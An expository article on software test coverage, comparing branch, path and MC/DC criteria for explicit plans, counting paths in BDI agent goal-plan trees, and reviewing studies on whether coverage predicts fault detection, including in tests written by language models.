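# Test coverage for learned policies and for explicit plans

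## What a coverage criterion counts

Test coverage measures how much of a system a set of tests has exercised. Testers need such a measure because they can almost never try every input. Even a program that reads two ordinary numbers has more possible inputs than anyone could run in a lifetime, so testers pick a few and hope that these represent the rest. A coverage criterion guides the choice by listing the things in the system that the tests must reach. The coverage score is the share of the list that the tests have reached.

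Test coverage was developed for programs that people write, and it carries over easily to some systems that choose actions and badly to others. A policy is a rule that maps situations to actions. An explicit plan is a policy that someone has written out as checks and actions that a person can list and read, usually as a decision tree. A learned policy is one that training has fitted to data or to reward, usually a neural network. Either could fly the same drone, but the written plan already has a list of parts to test and the network does not, so researchers have had to invent lists for networks. The usefulness of any such list depends on what it counts, whether anyone can complete it, and whether completing more of it reveals more faults.

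Even for ordinary programs, researchers once hoped for more from such lists. Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, trace the question of test adequacy to Goodenough and Gerhart, who in 1975 wanted a criterion that would guarantee that a program which passed contained no errors. For this to hold, all suites that met the criterion had to give the same verdict on a program, and for every error at least one of those suites had to be able to expose it. Researchers soon showed that no computable criterion meets both requirements, so every criterion used since then is an approximation.

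### Targets, oracles and faults

A test suite is the set of inputs that a tester runs on a system. A test target is one item that a criterion requires the suite to cover, such as one outcome of one check. Pezzè and Young (2007) call it a test obligation. Zhu and colleagues distinguish two uses of a criterion. It can be a measure, which takes a program, its specification and a test suite and returns a number between 0 and 1. It can also be a stopping rule, which only tells the tester whether the suite has reached an agreed number or needs more testing.

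Neither use checks whether the system responded correctly to a test. Whatever makes that judgment is called the test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, dates the term to 1978. Some oracles take almost no effort to build, such as a program that detects whether another program has crashed. But many systems have no formal specification to check against, so a person has to judge each response.

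Under Pezzè and Young's definition, a suite satisfies a coverage criterion only if every test in it also passes. Zhu and colleagues report an objection by Weyuker that seems decisive. A program can pass a complete suite and then fail one further test. If passing were part of the criterion, adding that test would make the suite incomplete, which would penalize the tester for finding a failure. It is cleaner to use coverage to record what ran and the oracle to determine whether the results are correct.

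A full coverage score can mean very little. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) compared test suites written by language models across 40 combinations of model and prompt. The median suite for each combination ran 100% of the lines of code, so line coverage could not rank the combinations, although the models differed in how reliably their suites executed at all.

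A fault is a defect in the system that makes it respond wrongly to some input. If a programmer types 2 instead of 20 in a drone's plan, the typo is a fault, but it does no harm until the drone meets a situation in which the two numbers lead to different actions. In a learned policy, nobody can point to a mistyped line, and the term "fault" is used more loosely. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) lists meanings that range from a wrong prediction to a badly chosen training setting, so a count of "faults found" in a network is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

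### Branches and paths

Take a delivery drone with the following plan.

- Is the battery below 20%?
  - Yes: is the nearest landing pad clear?
    - Yes: land on the pad.
    - No: land in a field.
  - No: does the wind exceed 12 m/s?
    - Yes: return home.
    - No: continue.

There are three checks with two outcomes each, which makes 6 branch outcomes. Branch coverage is the share of these that some test has taken. A path is a complete route from the first check to a final action, and the plan has 4 of them. Path coverage is the share of paths that some test has followed. Four tests complete both lists:

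| Test | Battery | Pad | Wind | Action | Branch outcomes so far | Paths so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | clear | any | lands on the pad | 2 of 6 | 1 of 4 |
| 2 | 12% | blocked | any | lands in a field | 3 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| 3 | 70% | any | 15 m/s | returns home | 5 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
| 4 | 70% | any | 5 m/s | continues | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 |

Three tests would not be enough for either list. Each final step belongs to exactly one path. For example, "pad blocked" can only be reached through "battery below 20%". A tester who covers every branch must therefore reach every leaf, or endpoint of the tree, and so follows every path. This holds for any plan that is purely a tree. The list of paths also stays short, because each new check replaces one leaf with two. A tree of *k* yes/no checks has 2*k* branch outcomes and only *k* + 1 paths.

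Path coverage can require more tests than branch coverage when branches rejoin and then split again. *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) gives a small program that does A or B depending on a condition, then does C in either case. This program has two paths. Adding a second check of the same kind after C raises the number of paths to four, but two tests can cover all four branch outcomes.

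As checks are added, the number of paths grows much faster than the number of branch outcomes. Suppose the drone runs 20 yes/no checks in sequence before take-off, continuing whatever the answer to each. There are 40 branch outcomes and 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 paths. If any combination of answers is possible, two tests, one with every answer "yes" and one with every answer "no", cover all 40 outcomes. Branch coverage is then 100%, with 1,048,574 paths untested.

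A fault can easily go unnoticed on an untested route. For example, the fifth check might store the height limit in feet instead of metres if the map is American, and the ninth might convert feet to metres if the operator has switched on unit conversion. The limit is correct when both conditions are true or both are false. When only the first is true, the drone treats a limit of 400 feet as 400 metres. CodeGuru's *Definitions and Benefits of Path, Branch, and Statement Coverage* works through a real piece of code with the same weakness, in which two passing tests cover all six outcomes of three consecutive checks but miss a bug on a route that neither test took.

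Other criteria require more than 2 tests but fewer than a million. Zhu and colleagues describe one from McCabe, who proposed in 1976 testing only independent paths, meaning that no path is a combination of others already run. For the 20 checks this takes 21 tests, for instance one where every answer is "no" and 20 that each change a single answer to "yes". Those 21 would catch the mix-up of feet and metres but miss a fault that appears only when two particular answers are "yes" and a third is "no". For the drone's original tree, the same rule requires 4 tests, which cover all the paths.

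Loops can make the number of paths infinite, because a program may repeat a step any number of times. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues consider path coverage too strong for most programs. Testers who use it anyway cap the number of repetitions, often counting a loop as run either zero times or once. Winikoff and Cranefield still think paths are what testers should count for software agents, even though an agent's written plans can have a very large number of them. An agent's history matters because an action may go differently after a failed attempt than it would have at the start, and branch coverage does not capture this difference.

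Even complete path coverage doesn't account for the values of variables. Tests at 12% and 70% battery would take the same branches if the programmer had typed a threshold of 30% instead of 20%.

### Decisions with several conditions

Each of the drone's checks so far has tested one thing, but real checks often combine several. Suppose the drone may land only if the pad is clear, the wind is low and no person is nearby. Engineers call each of these requirements a condition and the whole check a decision. Three conditions, each true or false, have 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 combinations.

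Branch coverage requires only one test in which the drone lands and one in which it does not. A tester could use the case where all three conditions hold and the case where none does. Those two tests would give the same results if the programmer had written "or" instead of "and", or had left out the conditions on wind and people.

Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, closes this gap without requiring all eight combinations. For each condition it requires a pair of tests that show the outcome changing when that condition changes and the others stay put. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, give the minimal set for three conditions joined by "and", which is four tests:

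1. All three conditions hold, and the drone lands.
2. Only the pad condition fails, and the drone refuses.
3. Only the wind condition fails, and the drone refuses.
4. Only the condition about people fails, and the drone refuses.

Comparing test 1 with test 2 shows that the pad affects the decision by itself, and the other two pairs show the same for wind and people. The four remaining combinations, where two or three conditions fail at once, would add nothing to the score. The four tests also match the tree. If the drone checked the conditions one at a time and refused at the first failure, its plan would have four paths, and each test would follow one.

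In general, MC/DC needs at least *n* + 1 tests for *n* conditions, while testing every combination takes 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of the logical expressions in five airborne systems from 1995. About four in five expressions had a single condition, for which MC/DC requires no more than branch coverage, but two had 36 or more. Testing all combinations of 36 conditions would take nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second, while MC/DC could be achieved with 37 tests. DO-178B, the aviation guidance that the tutorial explains, requires MC/DC only for software at level A, its most critical level.

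The rule is hard to apply when one condition appears twice in a decision, as in "A and B, or A and C". Changing the first A also changes the second, so engineers have to analyse the logic to show what each occurrence does. NASA's software engineering handbook recommends avoiding this problem where possible by rewriting the requirement so that it no longer joins several conditions.

### What a usable score has to do

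Kim and colleagues name three properties that any coverage criterion should have. Adding tests must never lower the score *f*: if suite *X* is part of suite *Y*, then *f*(*X*) ≤ *f*(*Y*). The order of the tests must not matter. The score must also have a known maximum, so that a tester can tell when to stop. Counting the covered items on a finite list satisfies all three. For example, the drone's four tests reach 6 of 6 in any order, and a fifth test cannot lower that score.

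Zhu and colleagues set out a longer list of axioms for coverage scores. An empty suite scores 0 and an exhaustive one scores 1. Under the law of diminishing returns, which is also on the list, a test never adds more to the score of a suite than to the score of a smaller suite inside it. In the table, test 2 adds one branch outcome because test 1 has already covered the low-battery side, but it would have added two if it had run first.

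These requirements are worth stating because a published measure fails them. Yuan and colleagues proposed it in 2023 for neural networks, and it scores a test suite by how widely the network's internal values vary across the tests. Kim and colleagues work through the arithmetic for one internal value. Two tests that drive it to +10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding two more tests, at +5 and −5, lowers the variance to 62.5, although no test has been removed. Yuan and colleagues had suggested counting a test only if it raises the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. It is 100 if the tests at ±10 come first and 62.5 if the tests at ±5 come first. The measure also has no upper limit, so a tester cannot tell from the score when the suite is complete.

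A finite list can also have a maximum that no test suite can reach. If someone adds a check for "battery below 10%" on the side of the drone's tree where the battery is already at 20% or more, no input can produce a "yes" there, and branch coverage cannot exceed 7 of 8. A reader can spot the mistake in a tree this small. For programs in general, as Zhu and colleagues point out, no procedure can always decide whether a given statement is reachable, so a tester stuck at 97% may not know whether the last 3% can be covered. Developers often settle for a reasonable level below 100%.

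A neural network's code offers no useful list of things to count. The code carries out much the same multiplications and additions for every input, so almost any input runs all of it. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that a single random input reached 100% code coverage for most of the systems it tested. Training sets the numbers that determine the network's decisions, as *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) explains, so researchers began to count activated neurons, the network's small computing units, instead of lines and branches.

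## Counting branches and paths in a goal-plan tree

The branches and paths in a written plan can be listed, but there can be too many paths to test them all. The delivery drone's tree had only four paths because the drone made two checks and then acted once. Most software agents carry out several actions in a row, any of which may fail, and try something else when one does. Winikoff and Cranefield calculated how many paths this creates. In *How Testable are BDI Agents?* (2016), Winikoff then calculated how many tests would cover the branches alone. Neither study planted faults in an agent to see whether longer test suites found more of them.

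### How the agent picks a plan

These agents are belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) defines *beliefs* as the agent's information about the world, which may be wrong, *desires* as its long-term goals, and *intentions* as the goals it is actively pursuing. A programmer writes a library of plans for the agent. Each plan states which goal it serves, when the agent may use it, and what steps to take. A step is either an action or a smaller goal with plans of its own.

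Winikoff and Cranefield give the example of an agent that wants to get home. It may take the train if one is due, cycle if it has a bicycle and it isn't raining, or take the bus at any time. The agent discards the plans whose conditions are false, picks one of the others and carries out its steps in order. If a step fails, the agent drops that plan, checks the conditions again and picks a plan it has not yet tried. The goal fails only when no usable plan is left. So an agent that walks to the station and finds the trains delayed may switch to the bus, and if the bus drivers are on strike and the rain has stopped, it may cycle.

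A goal-plan tree is a diagram of these options. Each goal has its alternative plans below it, and one of them must succeed. Each plan has its steps below it, and all of them must succeed. A path is one complete run, including any failed attempts.

On a "successful" path, the agent achieves its goal but may still behave incorrectly. For example, a traffic controller could achieve its goal by turning every light at a junction green. Testers therefore still need an oracle to judge whether the agent behaved correctly on each run.

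### Nineteen paths from five actions

Winikoff and Cranefield use a small example with one goal and two plans. Plan P1 consists of actions a, b and c, and plan P2 of actions d and e. Suppose that any action can fail and that the agent may try either plan first.

If the agent never retries, P1 can succeed in one way and fail in three, at a, b or c. P2 can succeed in one way and fail in two. That makes 2 successful paths and 5 failed ones.

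If the agent does retry, every way of failing the first plan leads into the second plan:

| First attempt | Second attempt | Successful paths | Failed paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 succeeds | none | 1 | 0 |
| P1 fails (3 ways) | P2 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| P2 succeeds | none | 1 | 0 |
| P2 fails (2 ways) | P1 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Total | | 7 | 12 |

Covering every branch takes nine tests, compared with 19 for every path. Fewer tests are needed because, in Winikoff's method, all the ways in which P1 can fail lead to the same point, where P2 begins. When P1 goes first, three tests can cover its failures at a, b and c as well as the three outcomes of P2, which are failure at d, failure at e and success. A fourth test covers P1's success. When P2 goes first, one test covers its success, and four more cover its failures at d and e together with the four possible outcomes of P1.

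Path coverage requires more tests than branch coverage because it multiplies the numbers of outcomes, while branch coverage takes the larger number. If P1 can fail in three ways and P2 is then tried, with three possible outcomes, there are nine paths, but three tests cover the branches. Without retrying, the outcomes of the two plans don't combine, and both criteria require seven tests.

### How the numbers grow

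To study larger agents, Winikoff and Cranefield used regular trees described by three numbers. Each goal has *j* usable plans, each plan above the bottom layer has *k* sub-goals, and there are *d* layers of goals. A plan with sub-goals has one action before each sub-goal and one after the last, while a plan in the bottom layer has a single action. With *j* = 2, *k* = 2 and *d* = 3, the tree has 21 goals, 42 plans and 62 actions. The agent performs 13 of those actions in a run where nothing fails.

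We can count the paths from the bottom of the tree up. Suppose each of a goal's two plans can succeed in *S* ways and fail in *F* ways. Without retrying, the goal has 2*S* successful paths and 2*F* failed ones. With retrying, it has 2*S* + 2*FS* successful paths, because either plan may succeed at once or after the other has failed. It has 2*F*<sup>2</sup> failed paths, because both plans must fail and either may go first.

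For a plan with two sub-goals, let each sub-goal succeed in *s* ways and fail in *f* ways. The plan succeeds in *s*<sup>2</sup> ways. It fails in 1 + (*f* + *s*)(1 + *s*) ways: its opening action can fail, or either sub-goal can fail, or the action after either sub-goal can fail. Applying these rules layer by layer gives the following counts for the 62-action tree:

| Part of the tree | Successful / failed, no retrying | Successful / failed, with retrying |
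|---|---|---|
| Bottom plan | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Bottom goal | 2 / 2 | 4 / 2 |
| Middle plan | 4 / 13 | 16 / 31 |
| Middle goal | 8 / 26 | 1,024 / 1,922 |
| Top plan | 64 / 307 | 1,048,576 / 3,019,651 |
| Top goal | 128 / 614 | about 6.33 × 10<sup>12</sup> / 1.82 × 10<sup>13</sup> |

At a thousand tests a second, running all the paths in the bottom right cell would take nearly 800 years. Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, sets the path counts for four such trees beside the number of tests that would cover every branch:

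| Actions | *j* | *k* | *d* | Successful paths | Failed paths | Tests for all branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6.33 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 1.82 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 141 |
| 363 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.02 × 10<sup>107</sup> | 2.56 × 10<sup>107</sup> | 6,391 |
| 776 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.82 × 10<sup>157</sup> | 7.23 × 10<sup>157</sup> | 1,585 |
| 627 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.13 × 10<sup>184</sup> | 7.82 × 10<sup>184</sup> | 10,777 |

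The last column is not quite comparable with the two before it. Winikoff's 2016 abstract gives 78 tests for the smallest tree, not 141, and 2,961 for the next, not 6,391. According to the longer workshop version, in *Engineering Multi-Agent Systems*, edited by Baldoni, Müller and colleagues (2016), the higher figures allow for a goal that fails because none of its remaining plans is usable at that moment. The lower figures and the path counts both exclude this possibility, so 78 is the fairer number to compare with 24 trillion paths.

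Retrying accounts for most of the paths. Without it, the 62-action tree has 742 paths and the 363-action tree about 7.9 million. Retrying has much less effect on the number of branch tests, which rises from 64 to 78 in the smaller tree, assuming some plan is always usable. Winikoff concludes that switching retrying off makes no significant difference to branch coverage. The difference is small compared with the difference in paths, but in the 363-action tree retrying still raises the number of branch tests from 378 to 2,961, nearly eightfold. Goals in that tree have three plans instead of two, so the agent can try them in more orders.

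Winikoff and Cranefield acknowledge that real agents do not have such regular trees, so they counted the paths in an agent that the carmaker Daimler had used to run a business process. Its tree had 57 goals, with alternative plans only at the bottom. Even if each of those plans were a single action, the agent would have about 1.6 trillion paths with retrying and 1.1 million without. A regular tree of similar size would have more paths, but this agent still has too many for tests to cover them all.

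### Whether branches are enough

Winikoff and Cranefield count paths because branch coverage can miss the effects of an agent's history, as the nine tests for P1 and P2 show. One test might make P1 fail at a and let P2 succeed, another might make P1 fail at b and P2 at e, and a third might make P1 fail at c and P2 at d. Together with the other six, these tests cover every branch, but no test in the suite runs e after the agent has completed both a and b. If b moves something that e needs, the suite will miss the fault.

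If the programmer's condition for cycling home checks only that the agent owns a bicycle, the cycling plan works when the agent tries it first but fails when the agent has already walked to the station and left the bicycle behind. A test in which the agent abandons the train plan before walking to the station would cover the switch from train to bicycle without exposing the mistake.

Path coverage would require both of these missing runs. Winikoff and Cranefield's trees have no loops, so the number of paths is finite, but 10<sup>107</sup> paths are too many to test. In later work, Winikoff calls path coverage overly conservative and turns to branch coverage, which a standard textbook describes as "the generally accepted minimum". Branch coverage needs few enough tests to run, even for the larger trees. Winikoff treats the path and branch results as upper and lower bounds on the difficulty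 of testing an agent, and says that the feasibility of testing a whole BDI program "remains unsettled".

The history argument seems right about what branch coverage misses, but testers do not necessarily need to cover every path. In the bicycle example, it matters only whether the agent has left its bicycle behind, and many paths lead to that situation. A tester who knows which facts carry over from one plan to the next could test combinations of those facts and branches. Winikoff and Cranefield suggest using domain knowledge to choose tests, but they are not optimistic about it because there are so many paths.

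They also asked whether agents are harder to test than ordinary programs of the same size. An ordinary program with 62 statements and no loops has at most about 7 billion paths, compared with 24 trillion for the agent. The answer is less clear for branches. Winikoff compared the four trees with ordinary programs in which 1% of statements handle errors, a proportion based on surveys of real code. The agent needed more tests in three of the four cases. If some plan is always usable, as the path counts assume, the agent needs more tests in only two.

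Even a short list may contain paths that testers rarely reach by running the agent normally. In the 363-action tree, if each action fails 5% of the time, the agent misses its goal in 72% of runs if it doesn't retry, but in only 0.81% if it does. Most of the paths end in failure, and an agent that retries almost never follows them, so testers have to make actions fail on purpose to cover them.

*BT-Agent* (2026) applies repeatable faults to the calls that trigger a robot's skills. In some cases the robot stops short of its target but receives a report that it has arrived. Winikoff and Cranefield's trees have no separate path for this case, because they assume that an action either succeeds or fails and that the agent always knows which. A test suite could therefore cover every path in a tree without including a false report of success.

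### Keeping the list short

The simplest way to limit the number of paths is to keep the tree shallow. A mid-level goal in the 62-action tree has 2,946 paths, while the whole tree, one layer deeper, has 24 trillion. Removing retries would also work, but the agent could no longer recover from failures, and its failure rate would rise from under 1% to 72%.

Testers could instead test the parts separately. In the 62-action tree, covering every path through the four middle goals would take 11,784 tests in total. Another 62 tests would cover the top of the tree if testers replaced each middle goal with a stand-in that simply succeeds or fails. A computer could easily run all 11,846 tests. Winikoff and Cranefield doubt that the results would provide assurance about the whole agent, because it is hard to reproduce every situation in which the agent might pursue a sub-goal. For example, testers would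 miss the bicycle fault if they always started the cycling plan with the bicycle at hand.

The retry rule needs a limit as well, because an agent that could pick the same failed plan again might do so forever, and the number of paths would be infinite. BDI agents usually try each plan once. *Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes a robot that tries to pick up an object at most three times. Each pick has three successful paths and one failed path. Ten picks in a row have 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 successful paths, compared with one if the robot tries each pick only once.

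Ignoring runs with implausibly many failures helps much less. In the 363-action tree, about 10<sup>48</sup> paths remain even if at most a tenth of the actions in a run may fail.

Fixing the order of the alternatives is more effective. Many robots use behaviour trees, which resemble goal-plan trees. A sequence node runs its children in order and succeeds only if they all do, while a selector node tries its children until one succeeds. *BehaVerify* (2026) explains that the children have a fixed order, drawn from left to right. If P1 always goes before P2, the small example has 10 paths instead of 19, and covering its branches takes four tests instead of nine. The same change reduces the 62-action tree's paths from 24 trillion to about 55 million.

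Those figures assume that each action either succeeds or fails. A node in a behaviour tree can also return a "running" status, and the robot may then switch to a more urgent task. The robot in *Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems* leaves its task to recharge when the battery runs low, then resumes and skips the steps it has finished. It could be interrupted at many points, each of which adds a path.

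Meywerk, Herdt and Drechsler test robot plans with fuzzing, which runs a program on many partly random inputs and checks the results automatically. In *Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Plan-Based Robotics*, they use coverage to steer new inputs towards parts of the plan that earlier inputs did not reach. Erős, Åkesson and Bengtsson adapt MC/DC to the model that a controller uses to plan and act. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) derives test targets from the graph of a language-model workflow.

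### Checking without listing every path

A model checker searches the states a system can reach for one that breaks a stated rule. It can treat many similar cases together instead of running each path separately. Winikoff and Cranefield also see it as useful for testing in parts, because checking a sub-goal considers every situation in which it might arise, so engineers can combine the results for different sub-goals. When they wrote in 2014, however, model checkers could handle only quite small agent programs, and one of the main efforts to model-check BDI agents left out retrying, which produces most of the paths.

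Later tools have extended the approach to behaviour trees. Serbinowski and Johnson translated the trees automatically into models for nuXmv, an existing model checker, and checked an underwater robot's controller this way.

Automated planners, programs that search for a sequence of steps leading to a given result, can also search a tree. Yadav, Thangarajah and Sardina use one in *Agent Design Consistency Checking via Planning* to compare the design of a BDI agent with its requirements before anyone writes the code. An earlier method extracted every possible run, and the computation it needed grew at least exponentially with the number of parallel steps. Model checking did better but still scaled poorly and could not handle loops. In tests on more than 16,000 random designs, the planner was faster and solved more cases. But it checks only whether the design allows at least one run that meets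 the requirements, so a design can pass and still allow many runs that do not.

Unified Planning's *Behavior Tree Testing for Logistic Automation* describes a system that encodes a behaviour tree as a planning problem and uses a planner to search for an execution that exposes a fault. One such execution proves that the tree needs fixing. A complete search that finds none has covered every path in the model, but the model may leave out things that happen to the real robot, such as a false report that it has arrived.

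## Whether code coverage predicts fault finding in Java programs

Covering more of a program is worth the effort only if it helps testers find faults. Winikoff and Cranefield did not check this for agents, but other researchers have checked it for ordinary programs, mostly in Java. Their results differ, largely because test suites with higher coverage also tend to contain more tests, which makes it hard to tell whether they find more faults because of their coverage or their size.

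### Thirty-one thousand random suites

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five large open-source programs. For each program, they drew 1,000 random suites of each size from the program's own tests, 31,000 suites in all. The sizes were 3, 10, 30, 100 and so on, up to 3,000 tests where the program had enough.

Nobody knows all the real faults in a large program, so Inozemtseva and Holmes used mutants instead. A mutant is a copy of the program with one small deliberate change, such as a reversed condition or a deleted call. A test suite kills a mutant if at least one of its tests fails on it. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them. Inozemtseva and Holmes assumed that every mutant that survived the program's full suite was of this kind, and discarded up to 35% of the mutants. Some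 of the discarded mutants probably did behave differently from the original, but the developers' tests missed the difference.

Each suite received two scores. The first was the share of all the remaining mutants that the suite killed. This score rises with coverage almost automatically, because a suite cannot kill a mutant in code it never runs. The second score counted only mutants in code the suite ran, so it measured how thoroughly the suite tested that code.

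To compare these scores with coverage, they used Kendall's τ, which takes the suites two at a time. It is the share of pairs in which the suite with higher coverage also has the higher score, minus the share in which it has the lower score. If τ is 0.80, the two rankings agree on 90% of pairs. If τ is 0, they agree on only half. These are the results for statement coverage, the share of statements that a suite runs, with suites of all sizes pooled:

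| Program | Lines of code | Tests available | τ with share of all mutants killed | τ with share of reached mutants killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache POI | 283,845 | 1,415 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Closure | 724,089 | 7,947 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB | 178,018 | 628 | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart | 125,659 | 1,764 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time | 80,462 | 3,857 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Coverage looks like a good predictor of fault finding, except in HSQLDB, where the figure is negative. The suites with higher coverage there included tests that ran a lot of code but killed few of the mutants in it.

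### Why suite size confuses the comparison

Figures like these can mislead. Suppose, for example, that a program has 60 lines, 12 mutants and four tests, and that no two tests run the same line or kill the same mutant.

| Test | Lines run | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 4 |
| C | 20 | 2 |
| D | 20 | 4 |

Tests that run 20 lines kill no more mutants, on average, than tests that run 10. The same is true of suites of two tests. For example, A and B together run 20 lines and kill 6 mutants, while C and D run 40 lines and also kill 6. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between lines run and mutants killed is zero.

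If we pool all 14 possible suites of one, two or three tests, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation rises to 0.82. On average, suites of one test run 15 lines and kill 3 mutants, suites of two run 30 and kill 6, and suites of three run 45 and kill 9. Adding a test raises both numbers, which creates the correlation even though coverage doesn't predict which of two equally large suites kills more mutants. Statisticians call a variable like suite size in this example a confounder.

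When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, every correlation fell. For Joda Time, the correlation dropped from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, the correlation with the share of all mutants killed dropped from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still high enough to be useful. In general, the correlations were moderate for the share of all mutants killed and low for the share of reached mutants killed. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage can point developers to code that needs more tests, but that a coverage target is unlikely to produce an effective suite.

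They also found that branch coverage and a stricter measure, which requires testing every combination of conditions, predicted effectiveness no better than statement coverage. They suggested that aviation's MC/DC requirement might therefore add expense without adding quality. Their data offer little support for this, because the aviation rule requires 100% coverage and even the full suites of these five programs reached at most 70% on the stricter measure. Some earlier studies had found that coverage mattered only at very high levels.

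### Whether to hold size fixed

In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020), Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, including Holmes, argued against controlling for size in this way. They pointed out that a suite grows as developers write tests to exercise a new feature, reproduce a bug or cover more code, rather than to reach a certain number of tests. If developers add tests to raise coverage, the extra tests are part of how coverage helps, and holding size fixed removes some of the benefit. In the four-test example, a developer who wanted to run all 60 lines would need all four tests and would kill all 12 mutants.

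The number of tests is also a poor measure of effort, because a developer can merge or split tests without changing what they check.

Chen and colleagues' other objection is statistical. It concerns studies that ask whether a suite finds one particular fault, which has only two possible answers. If a share *p* of the suites find the fault and the coverage scores follow a bell curve, the correlation can be no higher than

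*r*<sub>max</sub> = φ(*z*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)),

where φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at the point that cuts off a share *p* of it. The maximum is about 0.80 when half the suites find the fault and 0.58 when a tenth or nine tenths do. For one real fault in Closure, 23 of the 6,068 available tests exposed it. A random tenth of the tests would include at least one of those 23 about 91% of the time, so the correlation could not exceed 0.56 however good the measure was.

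This is a serious problem for a 2018 study by Papadakis and colleagues, which correlated mutation scores with the detection of single real faults. It is less of a problem for Inozemtseva and Holmes's study, because their test suites could kill any number of mutants, from none to all of several thousand.

Chen and colleagues then compared ways of choosing tests, using 231 real faults from Defects4J, a public collection of bugs in open-source Java programs. For each fault, they built 100 suites by picking tests in random order and keeping each one only if it covered something new, until no test could add anything. On average, these suites were more likely to expose the fault than random suites of the same size. Up to the point where no test could add coverage, choosing tests by the mutants they killed was no better than choosing them by coverage. The best method was to use coverage first and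 then mutants.

Comparing tests chosen for coverage with the same number of random tests seems a fairer way to evaluate coverage than correlating coverage with fault finding across random suites, because it measures what a tester gains by following the criterion. This is also a reasonable standard for neural networks, on which researchers later ran similar correlation studies. Tests chosen by a network coverage measure should find more faults than the same number of tests chosen at random.

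But complete coverage was not a good reason to stop testing. When Chen and colleagues took suites that exposed a fault and shrank them while keeping full coverage, the smaller suites often missed the fault.

### Real bugs and tests written by language models

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) ran a similar study, *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, on tests written by 11 language models, most of them from 2025. They collected 101,123 tests for 318 methods (small units of Java code) from Defects4J. A suite detected a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the fixed version of the method and failed on the buggy one.

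When the models were given the fixed version, those whose suites had higher average branch coverage also detected more bugs. The correlation was 0.86, both overall and when every suite had exactly ten tests. It is based on only 13 points, one for each model or mode of a model. Stronger models may also be better both at reaching code and at checking results, in which case coverage would correlate with bug detection without causing it. Among suites by the same model, the correlation was typically below 0.2.

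Suite size made little difference in this study. Zhao and colleagues think this is because each suite tested a single method, so a longer suite usually meant the method needed more tests. Inozemtseva and Holmes had drawn tests from a pool for the whole program, where almost any extra test would reach new code.

Coverage stopped being useful when the models worked from the buggy version, which is closer to the situation of a tester looking for existing faults. One buggy method compared two pieces of text and wrongly reported that they differed if the program had stored them in different formats. A model given this code wrote a test that required the wrong answer. The test ran the faulty line and passed, so it added to coverage without revealing the bug.

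Other recent figures are harder to interpret. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* gives a correlation of only 0.10 between branch coverage and the share of mutants killed, but the suites all had near-full coverage, so there was little variation to correlate. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) describes a study by Kochhar and colleagues that found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of bugs recorded after release in 100 open-source Java projects. A popular project may record more bugs because more people use it.

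### Faults that full path coverage misses

Even a suite that covers all four paths in the delivery drone's tree can miss faults.

Tests that cover every path can miss a mistyped threshold. If a drone's code sets the landing threshold at 10% battery instead of the specified 20%, tests at 5% and 80% can cover every path and pass. At 15%, the drone should land, but it checks the wind instead and may carry on flying. If the tester chose battery levels at random between 0 and 100%, each test would have a one in ten chance of falling in the faulty range, and ten tests would all miss it 35% of the time.

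Path coverage also cannot reveal a check that nobody wrote. Suppose the wind sensor reads exactly 0 when it freezes, and the drone should land when this happens. The tree has no check for a frozen sensor, so it has no path for one. A test with a wind of 5 m/s passes and covers the path on which the drone continues. Howden called this a missing-path error. White, Cohen and Zeil (1981) cite his point that no method based on paths can systematically find such an error, especially when the missing check is for one exact value (reprinted in Chandrasekaran, White and Buttelmann, *Theoretical Foundations of Software Technology*, 1983). Testers have to find it from the specification or from what they know about drones.

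The plan may also match the specification and still be wrong in practice. The drone returns home when the wind exceeds 12 m/s. If home is 8 km upwind and the battery is at 25%, the drone may not get there. An oracle that compares the drone's action with the specification will pass this test, because the designers specified "return home". To find the mistake, the tester would have to fly the route or simulate it.

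### When one test is enough for a path

Goodenough and Gerhart proved in *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection* (1975) that properly structured tests can show that a program has no errors, but warned that covering every path is usually not enough. In *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy* (1976), Howden called a set of tests reliable if it exposes an error whenever the program contains one. No method can guarantee a reliable set for every program, but Howden identified classes of programs and errors for which testing each path is reliable.

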